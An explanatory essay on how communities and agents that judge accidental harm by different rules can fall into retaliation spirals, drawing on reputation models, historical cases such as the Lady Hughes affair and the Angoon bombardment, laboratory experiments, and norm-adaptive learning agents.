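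Two of these norms, Stern Judging and Simple Standing, differ only in how they classify helping a bad recipient. Under both, it is good to help a good recipient, bad to refuse one, and acceptable to refuse a bad one. Helping a bad recipient is bad under Stern Judging, whereas any action towards a bad recipient is good under Simple Standing. Both norms are evolutionarily stable when reputations are public.

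When agents judge privately, Stern Judging fails no matter how rare errors are. Two observers who disagree about a recipient will also disagree about anyone who helps or refuses that recipient, so disagreements multiply. Eventually, half the population considers any given agent good and the other half considers it bad. Agents who never help then have the same mixed reputation as everyone else, so they can spread.

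Simple Standing works better because observers who disagree about a recipient still agree that helping it was good. When errors are rare, the share of cooperative acts is about 1 − 2e, where e is the chance of a misjudgement, so a 1% error rate leaves about 98% cooperation. The norm is unstable if the recipient gains barely more than the helper gives up, or vastly more. With 10% errors, it was stable when the recipient gained three times what the helper gave up, as at the depot, but not when the ratio was 1.1 or less or 20 or more.

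In earlier simulations, Hilbe and colleagues found that Simple Standing could not sustain cooperation under private judgement. Fujimoto and Ohtsuki attribute the difference in results to the different tests used. They asked whether a rare newcomer would gain an advantage in a very large population, whereas Hilbe and colleagues studied how strategies take over through a process that includes chance. Simple Standing is therefore a promising but unproven remedy.

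Observers may also differ in how often they make mistakes. Le and Baek (2025), in *Response of social norms to individual differences in error-proneness*, modelled a population with one shared norm in which some observers never erred and others were close to guessing. Under five of the leading eight norms, including Simple Standing, careless observers gave others lower ratings. By their approximation, an observer that never errs gives an average rating of 0.75 out of 1 under Simple Standing, while one that guesses gives 0.5. A careless agent would therefore refuse to cooperate with more partners, even though it applies the same norm as everyone else.

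We can learn little from these models about a community divided between two excuse norms. Le and Baek gave every agent the same norm. Fujimoto and Ohtsuki allowed different norms, but only among a few newcomers to a population that otherwise agreed. No observer in either model asked whether a refusal was accidental.

The definitions of the two norms still suggest what might happen if half the observers at the depot were excusing and half were strict. After the battery failure and the storekeeper's reply, excusing observers would consider the courier good and the storekeeper bad, and strict observers would think the reverse. If the courier then asked the cleaner for help and everyone otherwise followed Stern Judging, the cleaner couldn't satisfy both groups, because strict observers would disapprove if it helped and excusing observers would disapprove if it refused. Under Simple Standing,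 it could keep a good reputation with both groups by helping. But a strict cleaner would consider the courier bad and refuse, and excusing observers would then consider the cleaner bad too, until it next helped somebody.

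## What happened when human communities judged the same accident by different rules?

The game-theory models leave out whether anyone intended a harm and who has the right to judge it, but real disputes usually involve both questions. The best-known dispute began with a ceremonial gunshot in southern China in 1784. Many Western writers describe it as a clash between a people who excused accidents and one that did not.

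### The Lady Hughes affair

China's Qing dynasty let European ships trade only at the port of Canton (now Guangzhou). The ships anchored at Whampoa, about twelve miles away. On 24 November 1784 the Lady Hughes, a privately owned British ship, fired a salute as a Danish ship left the anchorage. The shot hit a nearby Chinese boat and badly injured three men. According to The China Project's *Justice during imperial China*, Wu Yake died the next day and Wang Yunfa died on the 27th.

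Qing officials demanded that the British hand over the gunner. The British replied that he had fled, and the East India Company's council at Canton denied having any power over private ships. The historian Li Chen (2009) disputes both claims in *Law, Empire, and Historiography of Modern Sino-Western Relations*. The gunner stayed aboard the Lady Hughes throughout, and private traders needed a licence from the Company to do business in China.

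The officials then detained Smith, the officer in charge of the ship's cargo, and stopped trade. According to the British account, a false message in the name of a leading Chinese merchant lured Smith out, and soldiers with drawn swords took him into the city. The Western traders sent for armed boats. They later claimed that they sent for them only after the governor broke a promise to release Smith, which made the boats look like a response to a new offence. Chen found that they had ordered the boats before they received the promise.

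The governor announced that he was concerned only with the English, which weakened the traders' joint protest. About a week after the salute, the captain of the Lady Hughes gave up the gunner. According to the Company's records, a Chinese official promised to present the man's case favourably and expected him back in about 60 days. Samuel Shaw, an American merchant at the same meeting, wrote only that the officials would hold the gunner until the emperor decided his case. The British and the Americans both relied on interpreters, so it is hard to know what the official promised.

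The emperor issued his edict on 22 December. The execution, by strangulation, followed about five weeks after the surrender, according to *Chen, Chinese Law in Imperial Eyes*, Hoffman's review of Chen's later book. The British had expected leniency and felt betrayed.

### Did they disagree about intent, the salute or jurisdiction?

The familiar explanation, which the historian Hosea Ballou Morse gave in 1910, is that Western law judged acts by intention and Chinese law by result. The Victorian Web gives a similar account, in which the gunner failed to notice the boat and would have faced at most a charge of negligent homicide in Britain. If this is right, the British were in the courier's position and the Qing officials in the storekeeper's.

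Chen argues that the contrast is false. Both legal systems had a category for accidental killing that applied only if the death resulted from a lawful act. Firing the salute was illegal, because the Qing government banned foreigners from keeping guns in port. English law was also harsher than in the familiar account. William Blackstone, the leading English legal writer of the period, explained that the law presumed every killing to be malicious unless the accused proved otherwise. A court could also convict someone of murder for an act that was likely to kill, even if he had not meant to hurt anyone.

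Qing law had several grades of unintended killing. A man who fired towards an inhabited place without good reason faced a hundred strokes of the heavy bamboo and distant exile. A hunter whose unmarked trap killed a passer-by faced the same beating and three years of penal servitude. Chen thinks two deaths and the power of a ship's gun could have raised the gunner's penalty to execution without any finding that he meant to kill. But the surviving records don't show which statute the sentence was based on, so this is a reconstruction.

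One piece of evidence supports the familiar account. Two Company men reported that a Chinese judge called his government very moderate for demanding one foreigner for the lives of two of its subjects. No such remark appears in the emperor's edict. Chen plausibly suggests that the interpreter, a merchant with his own interests to protect, may have added or mistranslated it, though nobody can check this.

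It is also unclear how careful the gunner was. The China Project, drawing on Chen's later book, reports that the gunner warned his officer about the Chinese boat and fired only because the officer told him to. If so, the officer knew of the danger and the deaths came from recklessness. The China Project mentions more than one eyewitness, but one of Chen's sources, the American trader Robert Bennet Forbes, repeated in 1882 what he had heard around 1830.

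The ban on salutes is better documented, although officials often tolerated them. One side could therefore argue that the Lady Hughes broke the written rule by firing a gun, and the other that it followed the custom of the anchorage, where ships fired salutes every season.

The British and Chinese also disagreed about who should judge the gunner. The British had asked for exemption from Chinese law in 1670, 1715 and 1729, long before the affair, but they weren't consistent. In 1754 they wanted Chinese officials to prosecute a Frenchman for homicide, but in 1780 they objected when officials claimed jurisdiction over a French sailor who had killed a Portuguese one. *Jurisdictional Politics in Canton and the First English Translation* (Ong, 2010) argues that the Company benefited from this ambiguity. It said it accepted Chinese law but tested its limits, partly because much of the trade was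 illegal.

The quarrel was therefore more about jurisdiction and whether the salute was lawful than about intent. It resembles a dispute between two agents that would both excuse a blameless accident but disagree about whether this one was blameless and which of them should decide. The mismatch between the courier and the storekeeper is similar but not identical.

Later British writers nevertheless used the case as proof that Chinese justice ignored intent. They cited it to defend extraterritoriality, the exemption of foreigners in China from Chinese law, which Britain obtained by treaty in 1842 and 1843 and kept until 1943. Chen's abstract, in Legal History Blog's *Chen, Clash of Empires in the Realm of Law and History* (2007), describes the Lady Hughes as the main case the British relied on. The affair can't have created the demand for exemption, because there had been earlier requests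 for it. But it gave the British a grievance they could still use almost sixty years later, although the immediate conflict had ended within weeks.

### Cherokee law and a death in Alaska

The Cherokee, whose homeland was in the southern Appalachians, once had a homicide law that made no exception for accidents. Their newspaper, the Cherokee Phoenix, described the old rules about twenty years after the nation abolished them. The dead person's clan had to take revenge, and if the killer fled, his brother or nearest relative was liable in his place. In an example from an anthropology teacher's blog, Northier Than Thou, a borrowed horse throws and kills its rider, and the rider's clan may kill any member of the owner's clan.

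A blog is weak evidence for a legal rule, but a Cherokee law of 1810, printed in the Cherokee Phoenix, also suggests that the clans had not excused accidental killings. Under this law, the clans cancelled all the lives they owed one another and agreed that in future anyone who took a life "without malice intended" would not be guilty. That agreement would have had little purpose if the clans already excused accidents.

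According to a local-history page, Discover Kingsport's *Cherokee Law*, the old rule rested on a religious belief that the ghost of the dead person could not reach the next world until somebody from the responsible clan died. The killer's intentions would make no difference to the ghost, so a plea of accident would not have answered the complaint of the dead person's clan. The Cherokee applied much the same rule to other nations, the page adds, so one settler's accident could have put other settlers at risk. However, clans could choose to accept compensation instead of taking revenge, according to *A Law of Blood*, Million's (1973) review of the legal historian John Phillip Reid's book on Cherokee law.

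In Alaska, a dispute between the Tlingit people and American outsiders over a rule of this kind led to the destruction of a village. On 22 October 1882, an explosive whaling rocket malfunctioned and killed Tith Klane, a Tlingit shaman who was hunting whales from a Northwest Trading Company boat. His people asked the company for 200 blankets. According to a researcher's account in NDSU Magazine (2009), Tlingit tradition called for such a payment, but the company refused.

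The Tlingit workers seized two white employees and some boats and stopped work. The station's superintendent escaped to Sitka and asked the US Navy for help. When an armed party arrived, the Tlingit released the hostages, but the Navy's commander, Edgar Merriman, demanded 400 blankets as a penalty. The village of Angoon collected only 81, and the Navy then shelled and burned the village, destroying homes, canoes and winter food. Six children died. The Maritime Executive's *After 140 Years, U.S. Navy Apologizes for Attack on Alaskan Village* reports that all parties agree Klane's death was accidental.

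Angoon is therefore a better match for the depot than Canton. The two sides agreed on how the man died but not on what should follow. The Tlingit held hostages to secure a debt, as the storekeeper kept a pallet, and the Navy treated this as a new offence. Each response was also harsher than the last. The Tlingit demanded 200 blankets and then took hostages. The Navy demanded 400 blankets and then attacked the whole village, and the exchange stopped there because only the Navy had warships.

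Even so, the company's refusal may have had little to do with accidents. The company may have thought that an accident created no debt, but it may also have thought that Tlingit law did not bind an American business, or that it had not caused the death. In *Compensation and the Social Structure of Misfortune* (1987), the sociologist Donald Black cites a Tlingit rule that covers almost exactly this situation. If a man died by accident while hunting with another clan, that clan had to compensate his own, whether or not any of its members had hurt him. The Tlingit appear to have treated the company as they would have treated a clan.

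Most of what the Navy knew came from the superintendent. According to a report by Healy, captain of one of the ships, the superintendent said the villagers would burn the company's buildings, wreck its boats and kill the hostages if the company did not pay (quoted in Kiffer, 2020, *US Navy Bombed Angoon 125 Years ago*). Local people say that no attack was ever planned. The Navy's own history long held that the village deserved the shelling, and tribal leaders told the Juneau Empire that they wanted the apology to correct this (*Long-awaited U.S. Navy apology for 1882 bombardment will bring healing to Angoon*). At least two Tlingit letters about the bombardment survive, so some of the Tlingit side is on record.

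The English records from Canton have a similar bias. In them, the Company stated that Chinese officials did not appear to consider the offence capital and saw it as an unfortunate accident. Chen reads this as what the British believed the officials thought. John Francis Davis, a Company veteran, went further in 1836 and wrote that a Chinese official had admitted the killing was an accident. His account presented the British guess as an official's admission, which made the later execution look like a betrayal.

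Historians also remember these disputes because they ended badly. If the company had handed over 200 blankets in 1882, the only record of the payment might be a line in its accounts. Canton and Angoon show how such a conflict can develop, but not how often an accident between communities leads to one.

### Social distance and excuses

A community may excuse accidental harm more readily for some people than for others. Black argues that people hold an injurer more strictly liable, and care less about intent, when the injurer is socially distant from the victim. By social distance he means a lack of intimacy and differences in culture and status. The anthropologist Max Gluckman had proposed the link with intimacy, and a cross-cultural study by Mark Cooney found the same pattern in responses to homicide.

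The Lugbara of Uganda considered it unthinkable that a man would deliberately kill his brother, so they demanded neither revenge nor payment when one brother killed another. Other killings within the clan could require a payment of cattle, and killings outside it called for violent retaliation. The Bedouin of Cyrenaica in Libya always classed the killing of a woman as an accident, reasoning that no man would kill a woman intentionally. In both cases people decided what the killer had intended from who he and the victim were, so better evidence about the killing itself might not have changed their judgment.

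At the other extreme, outsiders could be held liable for an accident they had no part in. After several relatives of a Kwakiutl chief drowned on a canoe trip on the Pacific coast of Canada, men of his tribe killed eight sleeping members of another people so that others would mourn too.

Some of Black's evidence has another explanation. Among the Nuer of Sudan, a man who killed his own wife paid no compensation because he would have had to pay himself. Payment between close relatives can be pointless whether or not the harm was intended, so its absence doesn't show that the family excused the killing. Black also cites the Carib of Guyana, who excused every accidental injury, even a careless one, because they believed a broken taboo had caused it. He calls his evidence scattered and says his propositions need more testing.

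If Black is right, calling a community strict or excusing may be too simple, because it can excuse accidents among its own members and be strict with strangers. Two such communities need not fall into a spiral, since each might accept from strangers the same strictness it applies to them. But if each excuses its own members' accidents and punishes the other's, an accident by either side could start a spiral, whereas in the depot model only the excusing agent's accidents could. Black's cases concern how people treated outsiders who harmed them, and contain little about how those people expected outsiders to treat them.

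### How a dispute between two people spreads to their groups

At Whampoa, a single gunner fired, but officials detained a different man and stopped the trade of people who had not been there. *Criminal conflict as collective punishment* (Nakao and Chai, 2011) compares three explanations for why an offence by one person can lead to fighting between groups. The paper covers crimes such as murder, robbery and adultery, so applying its account to accidents extends it beyond those cases.

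Nakao and Chai's first explanation is that victims may know only which group the culprit belongs to, so they can't punish him without also punishing innocent people. They find this incomplete, because groups have fought even when everyone knew who the culprit was. It also fits Canton badly. The British were hiding the gunner, and Chen found no sign in the Company's records that his identity was ever in doubt, although Frederick Wakeman wrote in the *Cambridge History of China* that nobody could tell which gunner had fired the fatal shot and that the Chinese insisted on having a culprit.

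Avengers may also target relatives because the culprit cares about them, which makes the threat a stronger deterrent. Nakao and Chai found only one clear example, a Native American family that planned to kill a murderer's dearest friend.

In-group policing is the best-supported explanation. Outsiders find it hard to watch or discipline the members of another group, but the group can do both easily. By threatening everyone in the group, outsiders give it a reason to control its own members. In medieval Iceland, the fear of a feud made people restrain their neighbours. Among the Nyakyusa of Tanzania, a wronged husband who couldn't find his wife's lover might kill any man from the lover's village, which commonly led to war between the villages. Villages therefore banished adulterers and thieves.

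Smith's detention worked similarly. It pressured the British to hand over a man whom Chinese officials couldn't reach themselves, and they did so within days. But it did not persuade them that he had committed a crime. In-group policing works best when the group agrees that its member did something wrong. Nakao and Chai mention that neighbouring groups may disagree about this, and that an act that seems innocent to one can look like an insult to the other.

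When the injurer's group excuses an accident that the victim's group would punish, it has no reason of its own to discipline him. It is likely to see pressure on its other members as an attack on innocent people, and those members then have grievances too. The group could still avoid the conflict by preventing the accident. British captains, for example, could have stopped firing salutes in a crowded anchorage without considering the gunner a murderer.

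## What do laboratory experiments show about disagreement and retaliation?

The people at Canton and Angoon disagreed about several things at once, including who had the right to judge, so it is hard to tell how much of the damage came from different rules about accidents. Experimenters can separate these causes. Two laboratory studies examined disagreements about what is fair, but neither involved an accident. Two others exposed people to accidental harm but didn't pair people who disagreed about whether to excuse it.

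### Feuds over a shared pot

Economists often study cooperation with a public-good game. Each player receives some money and decides how much to put into a common pot. Each dollar contributed gives the group more than a dollar in total but returns less than a dollar to the contributor, so a selfish player contributes nothing. In many versions, players can then fine each other.

*Normative conflict and feuds* (Nikiforakis, Noussair and Wilkening, 2012) used such a game to test whether competing rules lead to feuds, which it defines as sequences of retaliatory punishments. In one setting, everyone benefited equally from the pot. In the other, some players benefited more, so more than one rule about contributions seemed reasonable.

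An invented example shows how unequal benefits create competing rules. Ann, Ben and Carl have $20 each, and every dollar put in the pot returns $0.75 to Ann and $0.50 to each of the others. If they all put in $20, Ann ends up with $45 and the other two with $30 each. Ann can say this is fair because everyone contributed the same amount. Ben can reply that everyone should end up with the same amount, which happens if Ann puts in $20 and the other two put in $10 each. If Ann fines Ben for putting in only $10, she thinks she is punishing a cheat. Ben has kept to his own rule, so he may see the fine as an unprovoked attack and fine her back.

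Nikiforakis and his co-authors found that punishment was much more likely to provoke counter-punishment and start a feud when benefits were unequal. The possibility of a feud helped sustain contributions, but the cost of feuding cancelled out all the group's gains from those contributions.

This is good evidence that feuds are more common where several rules are plausible, but weaker evidence that belief in a rule causes feuds, because unequal benefits also change what each player stands to gain. Ben might fine Ann because he resents her larger profit, not because he thinks she broke a rule. The players were also punishing deliberate choices, so no player claimed to have caused harm by accident.

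Agreement about contributions doesn't prevent retaliation either. In a public-good experiment by Nicklisch and Wolff (2010), punishers and bystanders applied the rule that everyone should contribute the full amount. Players still retaliated in the later stages of punishment, and bystanders favoured retaliation when a punishment had been harsh. Similarly, the courier might accept that it owed something for the glass but still fight back if the storekeeper took too much.

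### Dividing money that two people earned

In *How Norms Can Generate Conflict*, Winter, Rauhut and Helbing (2012) used the ultimatum game to work out which rule each participant followed. In this game, a proposer suggests how to divide a sum of money and a responder accepts or rejects the offer. If the responder rejects it, both get nothing.

Five days before the experiment, the 92 Leipzig University students received a seven-page article about the Palace of Westminster. In the laboratory, they answered 20 questions about it and earned one euro for each correct answer. The researchers then paired the students and pooled each pair's earnings. An equality rule would give each student half of the pool, while an equity rule would give each the amount they had earned.

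Every student stated what they would offer, and the least they would accept, for each amount the other person might have earned. As proposers, 50 students followed equality and 36 followed equity. As responders, 48 followed equality, 23 followed equity and 18 would accept very little. A few switched to whichever rule favoured them.

A simple model explains when a deal becomes impossible. Let N be the share that a player's rule entitles them to, and let k measure how committed they are to the rule. The player prefers no deal to any share smaller than

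kN/(1 + k).

When k is 4, for example, the player insists on at least 80% of the entitlement. If both players follow the same rule, their entitlements add up to 100% of the money, so some division always satisfies both. If they follow different rules, the entitlements can add up to more. An equity proposer who earned 90% of the money would insist on at least 72% and an equality responder on at least 40%, so no division would satisfy both. If the proposer had earned only 60%, the minimums would be 48% and 40%, and the players could agree.

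Winter and colleagues then took the 70 students who followed equality or equity in both roles and compared each one's offers with everyone else's minimums. Responders rejected 39% of offers from proposers who followed a different rule and 32% from proposers who followed the same rule. The difference came from equality proposers' offers, which equity responders rejected 44% of the time and equality responders rejected 31% of the time. For equity proposers, the responder's rule made almost no difference. The model predicts conflict in both directions, but the researchers found it in only one, and they suggest that the hypothetical questions may explain why.

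Unequal effort mattered more. Across all the students, the estimated chance of rejection rose from 25% when both had earned similar amounts to 55% when one had earned almost everything. People who follow different rules may not notice the difference until a case comes up where the rules lead to different decisions.

The overall gap of seven percentage points is modest, and nearly a third of offers failed even between people who shared a rule. Some of them agreed on the principle but disagreed about how far a proposer could depart from it. A rejection ended the game, so the experiment shows how different rules can prevent a deal but not whether they lead to repeated retaliation.

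### Punishing an unlucky roll

In *Accidental Outcomes Guide Punishment in a “Trembling Hand” Game*, Cushman, Dreber and colleagues (2009) separated what a person intended from what happened. The first player divided $10 by choosing one of three dice and rolling it. Four faces of the selfish die gave the first player everything, one split the money evenly, and one gave it all to the second player. Of the other two dice, one favoured an even split and the other favoured giving everything to the second player, but any die could produce any of the three results. The first player could therefore choose the die that favoured an even split and still leave the second player with nothing.

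The second player could add up to $9 to the first player's earnings or take up to $9 away. The second player chose a response to each combination of die and result before learning which had occurred. The study had 180 participants, with 30 pairs in this version and 30 in each of two comparison groups.

The result of the roll affected second players' responses far more than the choice of die. A selfish result lowered the average response by $4.29 compared with an even split, while choosing the selfish die lowered it by $1.47 compared with choosing the fair one. Of the 30 second players, 11 responded only to the result, 14 responded to both the result and the die, and five always gave $9. None responded only to the die, which is what someone who fully excused accidents would do.

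Some of this may have been an attempt to even out the money. In one comparison group, the first players had to roll a single die that gave each result an equal chance. A selfish result still lowered the response, but only by $2.17, so the remaining $2.12 seems to depend on the first player having some control over the result. In the other comparison group, where the first player chose the division directly, a selfish choice lowered the response by $5.77.

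Cushman and colleagues suggest that people punish accidents to teach a lesson to someone who could prevent the next one, or to protect themselves against deception. Neither reason applied in this experiment, because the players met only once, anonymously, and knew which die the first player had chosen. The researchers think the players may have brought the habit from everyday life, where both reasons often apply.

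The experiment shows that people will punish a harm they know was unintended, but it probably makes punishment too easy. Taking money cost the second player nothing, and the experimenters carried out that player's response in only one game in ten. The first player also had no chance to reply, so retaliation could not escalate.

### Seeing what the other player meant to do

People rely much more on intentions when they expect to meet again. Rand, Fudenberg and Dreber (2015), in *It's the thought that counts*, studied a repeated prisoner's dilemma in which a computer reversed one intended move in eight. After each round, the game had a seven in eight chance of continuing, so games lasted about eight rounds on average. One group of players saw their partner's intended and actual moves, a second saw only the actual moves, and a third played without errors.

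The researchers also varied whether cooperating gave the partner 1.5 times or 4 times what it cost. In all, 338 people took part. The table gives the share of cooperative choices in the last four games of each session.

| Benefit of cooperation relative to its cost | Errors, intentions hidden | Errors, intentions visible | No errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 times | 32% | 60% | 49% |
| 4 times | 59% | 75% | 78% |

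Showing players their partners' intentions brought cooperation back to about the level in games without errors. When a partner's intended and actual moves differed, players based their next move on the intention 82% of the time. Knowing the intention let them forgive accidents without also forgiving as many deliberate defections. At the higher benefit, players who could see only actual moves overlooked a partner's first defection 66% of the time, while players who could see intentions overlooked a deliberate first defection 55% of the time.

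The data for hidden intentions came from an earlier study that matched partners differently, which weakens the comparison. Rand and colleagues cite a survey of almost 40,000 observations that found the matching method made no difference to cooperation.

A minority of players still punished accidents. At the lower benefit, an estimated 15% (about seven of only 44 players) counted an accidental defection as a real one, although they retaliated only after two bad rounds in a row. At the higher benefit, about 19% used a more forgiving strategy that also excused a partner who had meant to defect but cooperated by accident. Players didn't learn to ignore outcomes with practice, and may have come to rely on them more.

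The lower-benefit game therefore seems to have included both strict and excusing players, and they still cooperated 60% of the time. The strict strategy earned an estimated 5.2 points a game, compared with 5.5 for the best strategies, a difference that was not statistically significant. This is some evidence that a few strict players need not ruin cooperation. However, these averages cover every partner a player might meet, so some pairs could have had long conflicts that the averages don't show.

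The different results of the dice game and the repeated game have at least two possible explanations. Rand and colleagues emphasise repetition. Excusing an accident can preserve a profitable relationship, but in a single meeting there is none to preserve. They also cite a one-shot experiment by Charness and Levine, in which 59% of participants rewarded a partner whose good intention led to a good outcome, but only 28% did so when it led to a bad one.

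How the accident happens may also matter. In the dice game the first player chose which die to roll, whereas in the repeated game a computer changed the move after the player had chosen it. Rand and colleagues asked 96 people recruited online to judge a bad outcome after a cooperative choice. Those who read that the choice had gone wrong through an error rated the outcome 2.27 out of 7 for intentionality, while those who read the same odds described as a lottery rated it 3.33. At the depot, "the brakes failed" might similarly draw less blame than "the courier took a route with a small risk of brake failure", even if both were accurate.

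### The missing experiment

No published experiment seems to have paired people who disagree about excusing accidental harm and then let them retaliate against each other. *Ostracism and fines in a public goods game with accidental contributions* describes three similar experiments. They separate what players meant to contribute from what they actually contributed, and they let players fine or expel one another. But they don't compare pairs who agree about excusing accidents with pairs who disagree.

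A direct test could begin by asking people how they would respond to deliberate and accidental harms, as Cushman and colleagues did, and then sorting them into strict and excusing groups. However, strict people might also be more aggressive in general. To keep this from skewing the results, the experimenter could instead assign people to groups at random and have each group practise one rule until its members expected others to follow it.

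The experimenter would then form the same four pairings of injurer and victim as in the depot model. A computer error would cause the first harm, and both players would see the intended move, so they could not disagree about whether it was an accident. After that, either could keep paying to punish the other for as long as they liked. Engelmann and Nikiforakis have already designed a public-good experiment with open-ended punishment. Players can punish one another for punishing, and their actions determine how long a period lasts.

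If the model is right, retaliation should continue beyond the first reply only when an excusing player harms a strict one. If two strict players retaliated for just as long, the mismatch would not be the cause. The model would also be wrong if excusing injurers accepted the punishment. The experimenter could ask both players after each reply whether it was justified, to find out whether they judged the same act differently or were just angry.

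The test would need many more people than these studies used. By a standard calculation, it would need about 730 pairs in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference as small as the one between 32% and 39% in the ultimatum game. With 30 pairs per group, as in the dice game, it would detect only a very large difference.

An experiment could hide the intended moves from some pairs of players and show them to others. If showing the moves ended most conflicts, the players had mainly disagreed about the facts, and better records would help. If conflicts continued between injurers who excuse accidents and victims who don't, the players would also need to agree on a rule.

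Another version could let players leave. In *To Punish or to Leave*, which used a later version of the dice game, some participants could not punish the person who rolled but could choose a new partner for a later round. The researchers predicted that these participants would consider only which die the person had chosen, because intentions predict future behaviour better than an unlucky result does. If two players disagree about whether to excuse accidents, though, even a well-meaning partner could be a bad match, and a player who realised this might prefer to leave after the first retaliation.

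## Can learning agents discover and adapt to each other's rules?

In the depot model, each agent keeps to its own rule however long the retaliation lasts. An agent that learns could work out that its partner follows a different rule and change its own behaviour. In *Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI*, Stastny, Lyzhov and colleagues (2021) built agents that can do this. Their agents disagreed about how to divide gains, not about accidents, so the results apply to the courier and the storekeeper only by analogy.

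### Where an excuse norm fits

Stastny and colleagues imagine two companies that train their agents separately and then deploy them in the same setting. In their definition, a norm gives each agent a set of normal policies, a set of punishment policies and a rule, p, for detecting whether somebody has broken the norm. The rule takes the agent's history of observations, h, and returns true or false. The agent follows a punishment policy when p(h) is true and a normal policy otherwise.

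An excuse norm is part of the detection rule. The courier and the storekeeper behave the same way on ordinary days, and both punish by withholding help for a day. But once the history contains a battery failure, only the storekeeper's detection rule returns true. If they disagreed only about how long to withhold help, their punishment policies would differ instead.

### When separately trained agents meet

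In the simplest game in the paper that allows normative disagreement, two players each choose between two concerts, Bach and Stravinsky. If both choose Bach, the first player gets 4 and the second gets 1. If both choose Stravinsky, each gets 2. If they choose differently, neither gets anything. A player that wants the largest total chooses Bach, while one that wants the worse-off player to do as well as possible chooses Stravinsky. Both rules are impartial, but two players that follow different rules get nothing in every round.

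The other games were the repeated prisoner's dilemma and two coin games played on a grid. In the ordinary coin game, a player earns 1 for any coin but loses 2 when its partner takes a coin of its colour, so the players cooperate by leaving each other's coins alone. In the asymmetric version, the players must collect some coins together, and each of the other coins is available to only one player. Always collecting the shared coins gives the largest total but benefits one player more. Under a rule that also gives weight to equality, the other player can sometimes take a separate coin.

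The agents learned by one of two methods. An agent using learning with opponent-learning awareness (LOLA) considers how its own behaviour will change what its partner learns. An agent using approximate Markov tit-for-tat learns one policy for cooperating and another for punishing. It detects defection by comparing the rewards from its partner's actual move with those from a cooperative move. This comparison does not include intent, so the agent would treat an accident like a deliberate move with the same effect.

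Agents generally cooperated with separately trained partners in the prisoner's dilemma and the ordinary coin game, where there is one obvious way to cooperate. In the other two games, they did slightly worse with a separately trained partner than with the one they had trained with, and much worse if the new partner had a different idea of fairness. LOLA was a partial exception in the asymmetric coin game because almost all its agents learned to favour equality, so their ideas of fairness rarely differed.

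In the concert game, the tit-for-tat agents kept choosing different concerts from their partners. They didn't mistake the different choice for defection, but they had no way to respond to it. In the asymmetric coin game, they classified some moves that followed an impartial rule as defection and punished their partners for them. The coin game is the closest parallel to the depot, where the courier punishes the storekeeper for a reply that the storekeeper's norm requires.

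### Checking for disagreement before punishing

Stastny and colleagues then made the tit-for-tat agent norm-adaptive by giving it a set of acceptable fairness rules. The agent starts by following one of them. If its partner acts differently, the agent checks whether the partner is following another fairness rule. If so, the agent picks again from its own set. It punishes only if it detects a real defection.

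The table shows how well pairs did in the asymmetric coin game, on a scale where 0 is a complete breakdown and 1 is the best possible result under one of the two rules.

| First player accepts | Second player accepts largest total only | Second player accepts equality rule only | Second player accepts either |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest total only | 0.82 | 0.12 | 0.69 |
| Equality rule only | 0.92 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
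| Either | 0.85 | 0.91 | 0.91 |

The worst pair scored 0.12. Making the first player flexible raised this to 0.91, and making only the second player flexible raised it to 0.69.

The opposite mismatch did little damage, with a score of 0.92, probably because only the player who gains less from the shared coins has a reason to take extra. If that player follows the equality rule, a partner who cares only about the total may punish it. If the rules are swapped, that player takes nothing extra, so its partner has nothing to punish. The depot model has a similar asymmetry, since a spiral starts only when the excusing agent causes the accident.

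A norm-adaptive courier could apply the same check when the storekeeper withholds help on Tuesday. The refusal fits a rule of retaliating for one day after any harm. If the courier's set includes that rule, the courier can accept the loss of 3 and help again on Wednesday, which ends the retaliation. Nobody seems to have tested this with accidents. The approach would fail if the courier's set didn't include the storekeeper's rule. In the concert game, adaptive agents failed to coordinate only when they had no acceptable rule in common.

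Flexible agents are easier to exploit. In the concert game, a first player who would accept either concert gets 2 instead of 4 if its partner insists on Stravinsky. At the depot, a storekeeper willing to excuse the courier could pretend to be strict. It would save 1 after each accident by withholding help, and the courier would lose 3. If the courier has an accident on one day in a hundred, it loses an average of 0.03 a day this way, compared with the 2 a day it gains from cooperation. The courier therefore loses little by accepting a strict partner's rule when accidents are rare and retaliation is limited. But it should set a limit on what it will accept, or a partner could use one accident to justify withholding help for a month.

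The method also has practical limits. The researchers wrote the list of fairness rules by hand and let each tit-for-tat agent know its partner's rewards, which real companies might not disclose. When the agents judged a partner's move by simulating many steps ahead, noise in their estimates made them detect defections that had not happened. The researchers fixed this by comparing only the immediate rewards.

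### How long does it take to learn a partner's excuse norm?

The courier would prefer to know the storekeeper's rule before it has to respond to a retaliation. Suppose it thinks a new partner is equally likely to be strict or excusing. A strict partner punishes 90% of accidents. An excusing one punishes 10%, perhaps because it sometimes misjudges what happened. By Bayes' rule, one punished accident raises the probability that the partner is strict to

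(0.5 × 0.9) / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1) = 0.9.

A second raises it to 0.81/(0.81 + 0.01), or about 0.988.

Two observations are enough for near certainty, but collecting them can take a long time. If one interaction in a hundred ends in an accident, the courier needs about 200 interactions on average to see two accidents, and it has a 40% chance of seeing fewer than two in 200 interactions. Learning also takes longer if the two kinds of partner behave more alike. If strict partners punished 60% of accidents and excusing partners punished 40%, the courier would have to see eleven more punished accidents than excused ones to be as confident.

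The courier can't use ordinary days to tell strict partners from excusing ones, because both cooperate on those days, but it can use them to recognise a hostile partner. A hostile partner that withholds help on one ordinary day in ten has a 90% chance of doing so at least once in 22 days. By the time of its first accident, the courier may therefore know that the storekeeper is cooperative but not whether it is strict. After months of reliable help, the courier should take a single refusal straight after an accident as a sign of strictness rather than hostility.

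The courier could learn sooner by asking the storekeeper for its rule or by sharing records with other agents. If the storekeeper has twenty interactions a day and all of them go into a shared record, two accidents take about ten days to appear. But shared records could mislead the courier if the storekeeper is stricter with some agents than with others.

### Learning from other agents' punishments

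Vinitsky, Köster and colleagues (2021), in *A learning agent that acquires social norms from public sanctions*, tested agents that learn from a shared record of every occasion when one agent could have punished another and whether it did. Each agent uses the record to train a classifier that predicts whether the group would punish a behaviour. The agent gets a bonus for punishing behaviour that the classifier predicts the group would punish, and incurs a larger penalty for punishing anything else.

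In one game, agents planted berries of three colours, and each colour grew faster as it became more common. Groups with the classifier were more likely to settle on one colour, and they earned more even after subtracting what they lost to punishment. But some settled on blue, which none of the agents preferred to red or green. In a game about cleaning up pollution, agents that learned only from punishments they had seen themselves did better than agents without a classifier, but not as well as those with the full record.

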